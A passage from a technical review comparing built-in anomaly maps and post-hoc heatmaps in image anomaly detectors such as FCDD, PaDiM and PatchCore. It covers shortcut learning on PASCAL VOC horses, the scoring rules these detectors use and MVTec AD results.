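2. Shrink every map to the same small grid, which was 20 by 20 in the experiments.
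3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few links to the rest.

The last step uses the matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups.

Take six maps, three with their relevance in the corner and three with it on the animal, and link each map to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. With one extra link between the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero now, but the large jump after the second still points to two groups. SpRAy looks for this jump, called the eigengap. (The experiments used a rescaled version of L, which makes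 classes of different sizes comparable.)

SpRAy found four groups of horse maps for the Fisher vector classifier. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other things associated with riding. In the other two, it fell on the watermark, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. These two groups show the same shortcut, probably separated because resizing all the maps to the same shape puts the watermark in different places. SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance lies, so a person still has to identify what is there. A shortcut that appeared in a different place in each photograph might not form a group.

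When the researchers clustered the raw photographs, they found only one group. The watermark stood out in the classifier's heatmaps but not in the photographs.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was using a shortcut. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. On aeroplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this earlier when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A heatmap that marks a shortcut evidently helps only if someone finds the marked area suspicious.

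### FCDD on the same photographs

Liznerski and colleagues adapted the horse experiment to find out whether one-class detectors also learn such shortcuts. They reversed the usual test by making a single class, horses, the anomalous one. If FCDD had learned what horses look like, its map should be highest on the horse. High values elsewhere would suggest a shortcut.

On some photographs, the map was high on the watermark and low everywhere else. On others it was highest on bars, grids and fences, which the researchers attributed to the many pictures of horses jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas. The Fisher vector classifier had responded to hurdles too, so two very different models, examined with two kinds of map, shared the same weaknesses. Pretraining didn't prevent this, since FCDD's network for this experiment also started with layers pretrained on ImageNet, according to Bertoldo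 and Decencière.

The watermark finding is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the heatmaps. The receptive fields are 62 pixels wide and the images are 224, so a cell over the lower left corner can't react to a horse in the middle of the picture. That cell's value is also an exact part of the score. The colouring doesn't explain the finding either, because Liznerski and colleagues scaled these heatmaps using the whole test set and gave the strongest colour only to the top 1% of values.

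The finding about bars is less certain. A jumping horse's legs are close to the bar, so a cell centred on the bar may have both in its receptive field. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with their neural network. Its performance seemed to depend on whether a photograph contained a hurdle, but its LRP maps marked the jumping horse and its rider, not the hurdle.

FCDD's small receptive fields may have made these shortcuts more likely, since a watermark or a piece of fence fits into a 62-pixel window, while a whole horse often doesn't. This is a guess, because Liznerski and colleagues varied the receptive field on other datasets but not on this one.

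### Which images were nominal?

In the original paper, Liznerski and colleagues write that horses were anomalous and that the nominal training images came from ImageNet. In their 2022 reproduction, Bertoldo and Decencière instead write that the other PASCAL VOC classes were nominal and that ImageNet supplied the auxiliary outliers.

In the usual test of this kind, the anomalous classes appear only at test time. If that were true of the horses, FCDD would not have been trained on images with the watermark. A high value on the watermark would then mean only that the lettering was unfamiliar, not that the detector had learned to associate watermarks with horses.

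The original account is probably right. Liznerski and colleagues attribute their result to spurious features that separated the two groups well during training, which is possible only if the training data included horses. They also describe the experiment as a swap of their standard setup, where one class is nominal and an outside collection provides the outliers. Swapping the labels makes the horses anomalous and the ImageNet pictures nominal. The documentation that Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues published with their code is consistent with this account, since it allows the nominal class to have the label that normally marks anomalies. It doesn't confirm the account, because it doesn't list the data for this experiment. Bertoldo and Decencière may have been describing the test labels and ImageNet's usual role in the code.

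FCDD therefore learned from images labelled as horses and images labelled as nominal, which is close to supervised classification. But a bottle factory that trains only on good bottles has no labelled cracks whose accidental features the detector could learn. The experiment shows that FCDD's objective gives no protection when a shortcut separates the nominal images from the anomalous ones, but it is weaker evidence about detectors that have never seen a real anomaly. The setup also has a confounder, because all the anomalous training images came from one collection and all the nominal ones from another. Any consistent difference between PASCAL VOC and ImageNet pictures could have helped to separate them.

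Reversing the classes also made the watermark visible. If horses had been nominal, FCDD might have learned to treat the watermark as a sign of normality. The map would then have stayed near zero over the watermark, as it does over ordinary grass, and nobody could have told the two apart. FCDD's map has no negative values, so unlike LRP, it can't mark a feature that makes an image look more normal. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats mainly by the water around them, and in Lapuschkin and colleagues' LRP heatmaps, some of the boats have negative relevance because they cover up water.

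### How far the evidence goes

Either kind of map can expose a shortcut like the watermark, which is small, easy to name and well away from the horse. A preference for a certain coat texture would be much harder to spot, since both kinds of map would put their highest values on the horse and look sensible.

It is unknown how often FCDD's heatmaps expose the watermark. Liznerski and colleagues chose their watermark examples to illustrate the effect. Bertoldo and Decencière reran the experiment with the original code, checked the heatmaps by eye and saw similar flaws, which confirms that the effect occurs. However, they print only two examples and give no metric.

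Measuring it would not have been difficult. One could count the watermarked horses whose highest map value lies in the corner, much as researchers do in experiments with planted shortcuts. PASCAL VOC also provides a box around every object, which Bach and colleagues had used to measure a classifier's reliance on the surroundings:

μ = average positive relevance per pixel outside the box / average positive relevance per pixel inside it.

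The ratio μ was especially high for the Fisher vector classifier on boats and aeroplanes, where it relied on water and sky. The same ratio would work for FCDD's map.

It is also unclear whether someone who didn't expect the watermark would have noticed it in FCDD's maps. Researchers discovered the watermark through LRP maps, when nobody had reported it. Liznerski and colleagues knew about it from the start, and the earlier work had also described the hurdles. The aeroplane padding suggests that even experts can overlook a shortcut they aren't looking for.

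Neither paper on FCDD reports removing the watermark and scoring the photograph again. Removing it could change only the map cells whose receptive fields reach it. Suppose 50 of the 784 cells reach it and have an average value of 1, while the others average 0.1. The score is then 123.4, and removing the watermark could lower it to no less than 73.4. Whether FCDD would still flag the horse depends on the threshold. Liznerski and colleagues give no detection AUC for this experiment, so it isn't clear how well FCDD recognized horses with the watermark in place.

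## PaDiM and PatchCore, whose score comes from the worst patch

FCDD trains part of its network, and in the horse experiment it learned its shortcuts from images labelled as anomalous. PaDiM and PatchCore use only nominal images and train no network. Both take patch features from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet and measure how far each patch feature of a new image is from those of nominal images. These distances form the anomaly map. FCDD sums its map to get the score, but PaDiM and PatchCore use the largest value, so a single patch can get a bottle rejected.

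### PaDiM: a bell curve for every position

*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) compares each part of a picture with the same part of the training pictures. Its larger version joins features from the first three of the four stages of Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier, so the features for each part hold information about both fine texture and larger shapes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 56 by 56 cells with 1,792 numbers in each, and PaDiM keeps a random 550 of the numbers in each cell.

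Random choice beat principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to shorten vectors, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. With a smaller network and 100 numbers per cell, random choice reached a pixel AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.935 for PCA. Defard and colleagues suggest that the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that separate normal from anomalous.

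For each position in the grid, PaDiM fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the patch features that the training images have there. The Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. PaDiM adds 0.01 to every variance so that it can invert the matrix. The map value for a patch feature x is then its Mahalanobis distance,

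M(x) = sqrt((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which measures how far x is from the mean relative to the normal variation in that direction.

Suppose that a patch feature has only two numbers, called channels, which are independent and have variances of 1 and 0.01. If the first channel is 1 above its mean and the second is at its mean, the distance is sqrt(1²/1) = 1. If the second channel is 1 above its mean instead, the distance is sqrt(1²/0.01) = 10. The same change counts ten times as much because good bottles don't vary in the second channel. Its variance is 0.01 rather than 0 because that is the smallest PaDiM allows.

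The map shows an operator where the anomaly is, but not which channel changed. A shift of 10 in the first channel would also produce a 10 on the map.

PaDiM-Lite, a simplified version, works exactly like this example. It keeps only the variance of each channel, which saves memory on small devices (Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*). Its squared distance is a plain sum over channels, so an engineer could at least look up each channel's share.

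The full PaDiM also uses correlations, which make such shares hard to define. Suppose two channels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 1 above their means, the distance is only 1.03. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, the distance is 4.47, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is. These correlations help with localization. With the smaller network, Defard and colleagues got a pixel AUROC of 0.971 using one joint Gaussian, and 0.960 when they fitted separate Gaussians to the three stages and added up the maps.

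The minimum variance of 0.01 makes PaDiM very sensitive to kinds of change that are absent from its training images. The bottle category has 209 training images, so the patch features at one position can vary in at most 208 directions, but each has 550 numbers. In the other 342 directions the variance is exactly 0.01, and every deviation counts tenfold. A new lamp can cause a deviation in these directions as easily as a crack can.

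PaDiM's anomaly score for an image is the largest value in its anomaly map. On MVTec AD, PaDiM with a Wide ResNet reached a pixel AUROC of 0.975 and a detection AUROC of 0.953. With EfficientNet-B5, the detection AUROC was 0.979.

### Pictures that no longer line up

The objects in MVTec AD are centred and face the same way, which suits a detector that compares images position by position. Defard and colleagues therefore made a harder version of the dataset by rotating every training and test image by up to 10 degrees in either direction and cropping it at a random place. They averaged the results over five such versions.

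PaDiM's pixel AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.922, and its per-region overlap fell from 0.921 to 0.731. SPADE, an older detector that compares pictures with stored features, ended at 0.872 and 0.690, and a variational autoencoder at 0.621 and 0.278. Defard and colleagues conclude that PaDiM seems more robust than the others. That comparison is fair, but a loss of 19 points in overlap is still serious, and the smaller drop in pixel AUROC understates it.

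An example shows how misalignment could do this. Suppose a position at the edge of the bottle shows glass in half the training pictures and background in the other half, and one channel is 1 for glass and −1 for background. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. Glass and background both get a distance of about 1, but a defect with a value of 0 gets a distance of 0, so it scores as more normal than any good bottle.

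This can't be the whole explanation, though. Wood and leather have no fixed layout, yet PaDiM's overlap on the five textures fell from 0.932 to 0.779, almost as much as it did on the objects. Rotating and cropping may have made the task harder in other ways.

### PatchCore: one memory for all positions

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, avoids the problem by pooling the patches from all positions. It uses the second and third stages of the same Wide ResNet but omits the last because its grid is coarse and its features are too specialized to ImageNet's classes.

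PatchCore first replaces the features in each cell with their average over the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. This makes the features less sensitive to small shifts and gives each cell more context without making the grid coarser. Roth and colleagues got the best detection with this block size among the several they tried. PatchCore then enlarges the coarser grid of the third stage to match the second stage's grid and combines the two. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 28 by 28 cells, or 784 patch features.

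PatchCore stores the patch features of all the training images in a memory bank, which has 163,856 entries for the 209 training bottles. Searching that many is slow, so PatchCore thins the bank by greedy coreset selection. It repeatedly picks the entry farthest from those already chosen until it has, say, 1% of the bank. The aim is to leave no discarded entry far from a chosen one.

If five patch features are the single numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 9, and the procedure starts from 0, it adds 9 and then 5, so the three chosen entries cover the whole range. A random choice of three would include both 5 and 9 only 30% of the time. On MVTec AD, PatchCore's detection AUC was 0.991 with 25% of the entries and 0.990 with 1%. Most of the full bank was redundant, since test images used fewer than 30% of its entries, compared with nearly 95% of the entries in the 1% bank.

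Rare patches are likely to survive this thinning. If one training bottle had a bright reflection on its shoulder, the reflection would probably stay in the bank, while only a few of the thousands of plain glass patches would remain. PatchCore would then score a similar reflection as normal anywhere in the picture.

For each of a new bottle's 784 patch features, PatchCore finds the nearest bank entry and uses the distance to it as the value of the corresponding cell in the anomaly map. For display, it enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation and smooths it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 4 pixels, a setting that Roth and colleagues did not tune. The smoothing flattens sharp peaks, so a single cell that stands 10 above its neighbours ends up only about 3.7 above them in the heatmap. The score still depends on the original distance.

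### Two pictures with the same peak

PatchCore's score starts from the largest distance in the map, but the formula in the paper then multiplies it by a weight. Let d₁ be the distance from the most anomalous patch to its nearest bank entry. PatchCore looks up the b bank entries closest to that entry and measures how far the anomalous patch is from each of them, which gives the distances d₁, d₂, …, d_b. The score is

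s = d₁ × (1 − exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + … + exp(d_b))).

*Mahalanobis PatchCore* spells out that the b entries include the nearest entry itself, which is why d₁ appears in the sum. With b = 3, three pictures might come out like this:

| Distances from the top patch to three bank entries | Largest value in the map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 4, 7, 7 | 4 | 3.90 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3.33 |

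The maps for the first two pictures have the same maximum, but the second picture gets a much higher score. It also scores higher than the third picture, whose map has a higher maximum. Readers can't work out this ranking from the heatmaps, because they don't show d₂ or d₃.

The idea is that a match with an isolated bank entry is weaker evidence of normality than a match in a crowded part of the bank. Roth and colleagues write that they increase the score in such cases, but the weight is always below 1, so the formula lowers every score, and isolated cases least. The effect is limited because d₁ is the smallest of the distances, so the weight can't fall below 1 − 1/b. With nine entries, the number that *Mahalanobis PatchCore* uses, the score is between 89% and 100% of the map's maximum. The map is then a fairly good guide to the score, though two pictures with nearly equal peaks can still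 swap places in the ranking.

Not every implementation uses the weight. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* applies it to its own variants but runs the original PatchCore with the unweighted maximum. Readers therefore have to check the code to know how far a PatchCore heatmap explains the score.

### What the highest patch leaves out

With or without the weight, the rest of the map has no effect on the score, unlike in FCDD, where many faint cells can outweigh a bright spot. A bottle with one deep scratch can therefore get the same score as a bottle with twelve. To see what caused a rejection by PaDiM or PatchCore, an operator should look only at the peak. A heatmap with several red areas wrongly suggests that all of them contributed to the score.

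Roth and colleagues examined every image that PatchCore misclassified on MVTec AD. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, PatchCore raised 19 false alarms and missed 23 defects among 1,725 test images. In many of the misses, the map marked the right place, but its values were too low. A faint crack can stand out against the surrounding glass and still score lower than the noisiest patch of a good bottle. Pixel AUROC wouldn't reveal much of this problem, because most pixels can be ranked correctly even when the peak is below the threshold.

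Some of the false alarms came from harmless variation in the background. The built-in map was useful for these because it showed that PatchCore's high score came from outside the product. Other false alarms came from unusual but normal products, or from flaws that an annotator could reasonably have labelled as defects.

But the peak locates the cause only approximately. In this network, a cell has a receptive field of 91 pixels after the second stage and 267 after the third, which is wider than the picture, and PatchCore's averaging over neighbouring cells widens both. FCDD's pixel AUROC dropped to 0.75 when its receptive fields became that wide, but PatchCore reaches 0.981. Training may explain the difference. FCDD's objective rewards a high average wherever the high values are, so a cell with a wide receptive field can learn to respond to a distant defect. PatchCore's features are frozen,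 so they weren't trained on that objective, and they probably depend mostly on the middle of their receptive fields. Neither Defard and colleagues nor Roth and colleagues tested this by repairing the marked area and scoring the picture again. They compared their maps only with the annotators' masks.

PatchCore can give a second explanation that PaDiM can't. Every bank entry comes from one place in one training picture. If the engineer records these places, the inspection system can show the suspicious patch next to the nearest normal patch in the bank. If the system flagged a bottle because of a reflection, the operator would see two pieces of intact glass, one bright and one dull, and could guess that the lamp caused the alarm. This resembles Rudin's prototypes, since the retrieved patch is part of the calculation. But the cropped square may be misleading, as it has been with prototype-based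 classifiers, because the features also depend on the area around it.

PatchCore is trained without defects, which gives it some protection from the kind of shortcut that FCDD learned on the horses. Koshil, Wegener and colleagues (2024) gave up some of that protection in *Anomalous PatchCore* by fine-tuning the feature network on normal images and ten real defects per category. One training task is to classify whole images as normal or anomalous, which they warn could produce Clever Hans predictors. A second task, marking the defect pixel by pixel, pushes the network to rely on the defect itself.

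### From map to score in newer detectors

The plain maximum is still in use. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) merges two maps, one for damaged parts and one for wrongly arranged parts, and takes the largest pixel value of the result. *StructCore* (2026) criticizes the maximum for keeping one extreme response and ignoring how the evidence is spread over the image.

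Two imaginary maps, each with 784 cells and a background value of 1, show how much the choice matters. In the first, a pinhole raises one cell to 8, and in the second, a long scratch raises 40 cells to 5.

| Rule for the score | Pinhole | Scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cell | 8 | 5 |
| Mean of the top 1% (7 cells) | 2 | 5 |
| Share of cells above 2 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Mean of all cells | 1.01 | 1.20 |

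Taking the maximum ranks the pinhole as worse than the scratch, while every other rule reverses that order. The choice of rule doesn't change the maps, so their pixel AUROC stays the same.

*SubspaceAD* (2026) averages the highest few percent of the patch scores. *StructCore* adds a second score to an ordinary image score, measuring how unusual the map's overall pattern is compared with the maps of good training images. It describes that pattern with three numbers, one of which is the mean of the top 1%. *Panda* (2026), a detector for magnetic resonance scans of the pelvis, uses the share of the map above a cut-off, set so that 95% of the pixels in healthy training scans fall below it. The reasoning is that a maximum is sensitive to noise and a mean dilutes small anomalies. Under this rule, a pixel just above the cut-off counts as much as the brightest one in the scan, so the heatmap's colours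 exaggerate the peak's importance.

*One-Step Diffusion with Inverse Residual Fields for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) subtracts the smallest cell value from the largest and adds a term based on the squared values of all the cells. An operator couldn't compute this score by eye, but a program could recompute it from the original map.

For other detectors, even a program would fail, because part of the score comes from something that isn't in the map. *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026), on medical images, shows a map that adds the pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction to their feature differences, but the image score is the average of the feature differences alone. A spot that is bright only because of pixel differences adds nothing to the score.

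*Q-Former Autoencoder* (2025) computes several maps from different features and averages their maxima to get the score. The map it displays combines these maps pixel by pixel, using the mean according to the text but the maximum according to the formula. Suppose one map peaks at 6 on the neck of a bottle and another peaks at 2 on its base. The score is 4. If the displayed map uses the maximum, it peaks at 6. If it uses the mean, and each map is near zero at the other's peak, its highest value is about 3.

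A separate branch for the whole image further widens the gap between the map and the score. *GenAU* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can describe a picture in words as well as mark the defect. Half of the score comes from the map's maximum and half from how strongly the language part favours "defect" over "normal". If the map's maximum is 2 standard deviations above the usual level and the language half is 2 below it, they cancel out, and a picture with a bright red spot on its map gets an ordinary score. Explaining the language half would require post-hoc attribution, even though the detector has a built-in map.

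*Semantic-Deviation-Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026) looks for foreign objects among coal on a conveyor belt. One of its branches scores the image by the Mahalanobis distance of a single vector that summarizes the whole image. The branch's heatmap is based on how much each patch contributes to the deviation of a different summary, the average of the patch features, so it doesn't attribute the score itself. An extra step adjusts patches of ordinary coal, which would otherwise often get very high values. This makes the map more plausible but takes it further from the patches' calculated contributions.

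According to Roth and colleagues, SPADE (2020) detects anomalous images from features averaged over the whole image and localizes defects from finer features. When they gave it a single nominal image per category, its maps agreed well with the defect masks (pixel AUROC 0.919), but its image scores were often wrong (detection AUC 0.716).

### Correcting the memory bank by hand

A memory bank is easier to edit than a network's weights. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, August 2026) uses this to let a quality engineer fix a PatchCore detector without retraining it. The engineer labels misclassified pictures one at a time as "normal" or "defect". After a false alarm, the system adds the picture's patch features to the bank, so that similar patches look normal from then on. After a missed defect, it finds the picture's patch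 farthest from the bank and deletes the five entries closest to that patch.

Adding all 784 patches can be harmful if the bank already covers most of them. The recommended version therefore has a novelty gate, which adds a patch to the bank only if its distance to the nearest entry is larger than the median distance for normal patches.

A corrected picture gets a low score the next time because its own patches are now in the bank, which is memorization. To avoid measuring this, Abbas and colleagues randomly split the test images of each MVTec AD category, using 70% for corrections and the other 30% to measure detection. They repeated this for 20 splits and allowed up to 30 corrections in each.

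The table gives the detection AUC for six of the 15 categories. The last column gives the figures Roth and colleagues reported for the original PatchCore, with a bank of the same relative size and no corrections.

| Category | Before correction | All patches added | Only novel patches added | PatchCore in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
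| Zipper | 0.877 | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.992 |
| Screw | 0.870 | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Pill | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.970 |
| Grid | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.986 |

The first four categories improved clearly, and toothbrushes needed only about 13 reviews. Without the gate, six categories stayed the same or got worse, but with it only grid was still significantly worse than before.

But most of the corrected detectors still score below the uncorrected PatchCore of 2021. The test images differ slightly because Abbas and colleagues score only the held-out part, but that hardly explains the 17-point gap on toothbrushes before correction. They say they kept the initial scores low on purpose, to leave errors to correct, and that configurations light enough for factory hardware lose several points. However, Roth and colleagues averaged 0.990 with a single network at the same resolution, compared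 with 0.934 for Abbas and colleagues.

The scoring rule may explain some of the benefit of correction. Abbas and colleagues replace the distance to the nearest bank entry with the average distance to the nine nearest, and then take the maximum without reweighting. Greedy selection deliberately spreads the bank entries out, so a normal patch may have one entry at distance 1 and the next eight at distance 5. The average is then 4.6, where the original rule gives 1. Adding hundreds of patches from a similar picture would fill in those neighbours and lower the average. The original PatchCore doesn't have this weakness, so running the same corrections with the single nearest entry would show how much of the benefit comes from repairing it.

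The method looks more useful on a new production line. Ten good images per category give a bank of only 78 entries. Starting from that bank, corrections from up to 90 reviews significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and harmed none. In the median category, they closed 66% of the gap to an uncorrected bank built from all the training images. Metal nuts rose from 0.677 to 0.927, but corrections closed only 37% of the gap for capsules.

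Nearly all of the gain came from responding to false alarms. On toothbrushes, deleting entries after missed defects did not help by itself. The system chose which patch to target using the single nearest entry but scored patches using the average of nine, so the deletions often missed the patch that had set the score. When the researchers aimed the deletions at the right patch in a smaller trial, detection fell from 0.811 to about 0.55. A missed defect scores low because it resembles a normal entry, so deleting that entry makes good products look anomalous too. Adding a second memory bank for confirmed defects also failed, lowering the detection AUC on screws by 0.30.

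The researchers simulated the engineer's feedback using the dataset's labels. Every answer was therefore correct, so they call their results an upper bound. A real inspector who mistook a cracked bottle for a good one would add the crack to the memory bank as an example of normal glass.

The procedure also can't correct a shortcut that produces correct classifications, because only misclassified images come up for review. If every cracked bottle has the lamp's reflection on its shoulder and the detector flags the bottles because of the reflection, no one reviews them. If a good bottle had the same reflection, the detector would raise a false alarm, and a single correction might teach it to accept the reflection. The engineer labels whole images without marking the area responsible, so the anomaly map plays no part in deciding what enters the bank. This kind of correction also can't fix errors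 on defects where each patch looks normal, such as the MVTec AD cables whose wires are in the wrong order.

### Where MVTec AD scores stand

Detection on MVTec AD has had little room for improvement since 2021. These are averages over the 15 categories:

| Detector | Detection AUC | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PaDiM with Wide ResNet-50 (2020) | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| PatchCore, one network (2021) | 0.991 | 0.981 |
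| PatchCore, three networks and larger images (2021) | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| PatchCore, rerun for *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, main version (2026) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| *Mahalanobis PatchCore* with a second selection pass (2026) | 0.992 | 0.978 |

*Mahalanobis PatchCore* keeps the memory bank and, much like PaDiM, accounts for correlations between features when measuring distances, but it uses one covariance matrix for all positions. Its main benefit is that it needs about half the memory during training. The paper describes its main version as close to saturated on the benchmark average. All its runs use one fixed random seed, so a difference of 0.001 or 0.003 between versions may well be due to chance.

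An AUC of 0.99 doesn't mean 99% accuracy. PatchCore's 42 errors depend on a threshold that Roth and colleagues chose using the test labels, which a factory wouldn't have. Koshil and colleagues call the dataset almost noise-free, so it contains few cues that a model could use as shortcuts. Even so, changing how the images are resized can lower PatchCore's accuracy.

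## Gradient maps and built-in maps on similar detectors

Liznerski and colleagues compared FCDD's map with gradient maps of a different network, so they couldn't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the network. Three other detection ideas allow a closer comparison, because for each one researchers have built both a detector that needs gradients to locate a defect and one that computes a map itself. The detectors in each pair still differ in other ways, which could explain much of the gap between their maps.

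### CutPaste: one training task, two networks

In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) train a network on a pretext task, an artificial exercise used only to produce useful features. They cut out a rectangle covering 2% to 15% of a nominal photograph, change the rectangle's colours slightly and paste it back at a random place. In a variant called a scar, they paste a thin, tilted strip instead. The network learns to tell apart untouched pictures, pictures with a pasted rectangle and pictures with a scar. This is meant to produce features that also respond to real defects, which often interrupt a regular surface in a similar way.

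After training the network, Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian to its features on nominal images. A new image's anomaly score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between its features and the Gaussian's mean.

An easier pretext task can let the network learn a shortcut. When Li and colleagues covered a rectangle with plain grey instead of pasting in a piece of the picture, detection AUC was 0.713, compared with 0.909 for pasted rectangles. On screws the grey version scored 0.176, so it usually ranked good screws as more anomalous than defective ones. They suspect the network had found a naive solution to the task. FCDD's confetti, used the same way, reached 0.778, and the full three-way task reached 0.952.

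The image-level network takes in the whole photograph and averages the features of all cells into one vector, which discards their locations. Li and colleagues therefore use Grad-CAM to locate the defect, with a pixel AUROC of 0.883. They also train a patch-level network on small crops, which are 64 pixels wide according to the main text and 32 according to the appendix. This network scores overlapping windows spaced 4 pixels apart, and the smoothed grid of scores is a built-in map with a pixel AUROC of 0.960.

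The pretext task and the nominal photographs are the same, which makes this the closest of the three pairs. But the 7.7 points between the maps still don't isolate the effect of using gradients:

- The patch-level network learned from crops, so it has different weights and cannot react to anything outside its window.
- Its map is much finer. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 would have only 8 by 8 cells for these 256-pixel images.
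- For the eight categories whose objects are always aligned, the patch-level detector has a separate Gaussian for each position, as PaDiM does. The image-level detector has one Gaussian for the whole picture.

Grad-CAM also fits the image-level detector badly. Suppose that Li and colleagues apply it to the Gaussian score at the last convolutional layer, the usual choice, though the paper doesn't specify this. The vector f that the Gaussian scores is the average of N patch features, so the gradient of the score with respect to each patch feature is

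Σ⁻¹(f − μ) / N.

The gradient is the same for every cell, so all the spatial detail in the Grad-CAM map must come from the activations that Grad-CAM multiplies by the gradient.

In an example with one channel, the nominal mean is 5, the variance is 1, and four cells have activations of 5, 5, 5 and 9. Their average is 6, so the score is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.25 in each cell. The Grad-CAM map is 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.25, so each of the three normal cells gets more than half the value of the anomalous one. If the defect lowers the last activation to 1 instead, the score is again 0.5, but the gradient is −0.25 and every product is negative. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so the map is blank.

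Subtracting the mean of 5 from each activation before multiplying would give 0, 0, 0 and 1 in both cases, which adds up to twice the score. Real networks have hundreds of channels, and the errors may partly cancel. Still, some of the 7.7 points may come from this mismatch rather than from gradients in general.

Li and colleagues list missing cables, displaced transistors and flipped metal nuts among the failures of their maps. An image-level network might do better on such large defects, because a small window may contain nothing unusual. They report the Grad-CAM result only as an average over all categories, so readers cannot check whether it does.

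### Students that imitate a teacher

In a student–teacher detector, a student network learns from nominal images only to reproduce the features of a frozen teacher network pretrained on ImageNet. A crack produces features that the student never learned to reproduce, so the two networks' features differ there, and the size of the difference gives the anomaly score.

In *Multiresolution Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection*, Salehi, Sadjadi and colleagues (2020) compare the two networks at four layers. Their score combines the squared differences between the networks' activations with a measure of how much the activations differ in direction. To make the heatmap, they compute the gradient of this score with respect to each input pixel, blur the result and remove small specks.

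In *Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching for Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2021) compute the map directly from the features. At each cell, they scale the student's and the teacher's patch features to length 1 and take half the squared distance between them. The result is 0 if the features point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. They do this at three stages of the network, enlarge the three grids to image size and multiply them. The anomaly score is the largest value in the product.

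Multiplying means a defect has to show up at all three stages. Values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.125, while 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give 0.008. A defect that two stages mark strongly can therefore vanish from both the map and the score.

| | Salehi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly map | blurred gradient of the score | feature differences |
| Teacher | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
| Student | smaller than the teacher | same design as the teacher |
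| Layers compared | four, including the deepest | three, without the deepest |
| Image size (pixels) | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 |
| Image score | total disagreement | largest value in the map |
| Detection AUC | 0.877 | 0.955 |
| Pixel AUROC | 0.907 | 0.970 |

The built-in map has the higher pixel AUROC in all 15 categories of MVTec AD. The lead is about one point on leather and almost 15 points on tiles.

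But Wang and colleagues' detector is also better at telling good products from bad ones, by nearly 8 points. The gradient map can't cause this difference, because Salehi and colleagues don't use it to compute the score. Their detector either had less informative feature differences or combined them less well. If the differences were less informative, any map of that detector would probably have been worse.

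Wang and colleagues' own experiments show how much these other choices matter. Their pixel AUROC is 0.860 with the deepest stage alone and 0.970 with the best three stages, a difference of 11 points. Pretraining the teacher on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet lowers the score from 0.970 to 0.931, a difference of 4 points. The gap between the two papers is 6 points, and neither of these changes involves a gradient.

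The gradient map may mark pixels that don't affect the score. According to Salehi and colleagues, localization needs one backward pass through the student. If that pass really leaves out the teacher, it gives only part of the gradient, because changing a pixel also changes the teacher's features. When changing a pixel moves both networks' features by the same amount, their disagreement stays the same, and so does the score. The partial gradient could still be large at that pixel, and the heatmap would then mark it.

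Salehi and colleagues could also have drawn a built-in map from the detector they already had. The squared differences are a sum over cells. The directional part can be rewritten as one too, since for any two vectors a and b

1 − cos(a, b) = ½ ‖a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖‖².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, and each square belongs to one cell. The score, apart from a constant, therefore divides exactly among the cells of the four layers. Comparing the resulting map with the gradient map would have required no further training.

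Later work builds on both approaches. In *Contrastive Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection in Multi-Illumination/Focus Display Images*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) start from Salehi and colleagues' detector to find minute defects on display screens. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with an Enhanced Teacher for Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching* (2025) improves the teacher in Wang and colleagues' method and reaches a pixel AUROC of 0.977.

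### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. Here it takes the features y of an image and outputs a vector z of the same length. Training on nominal images makes z follow a standard bell curve around zero, by minimizing

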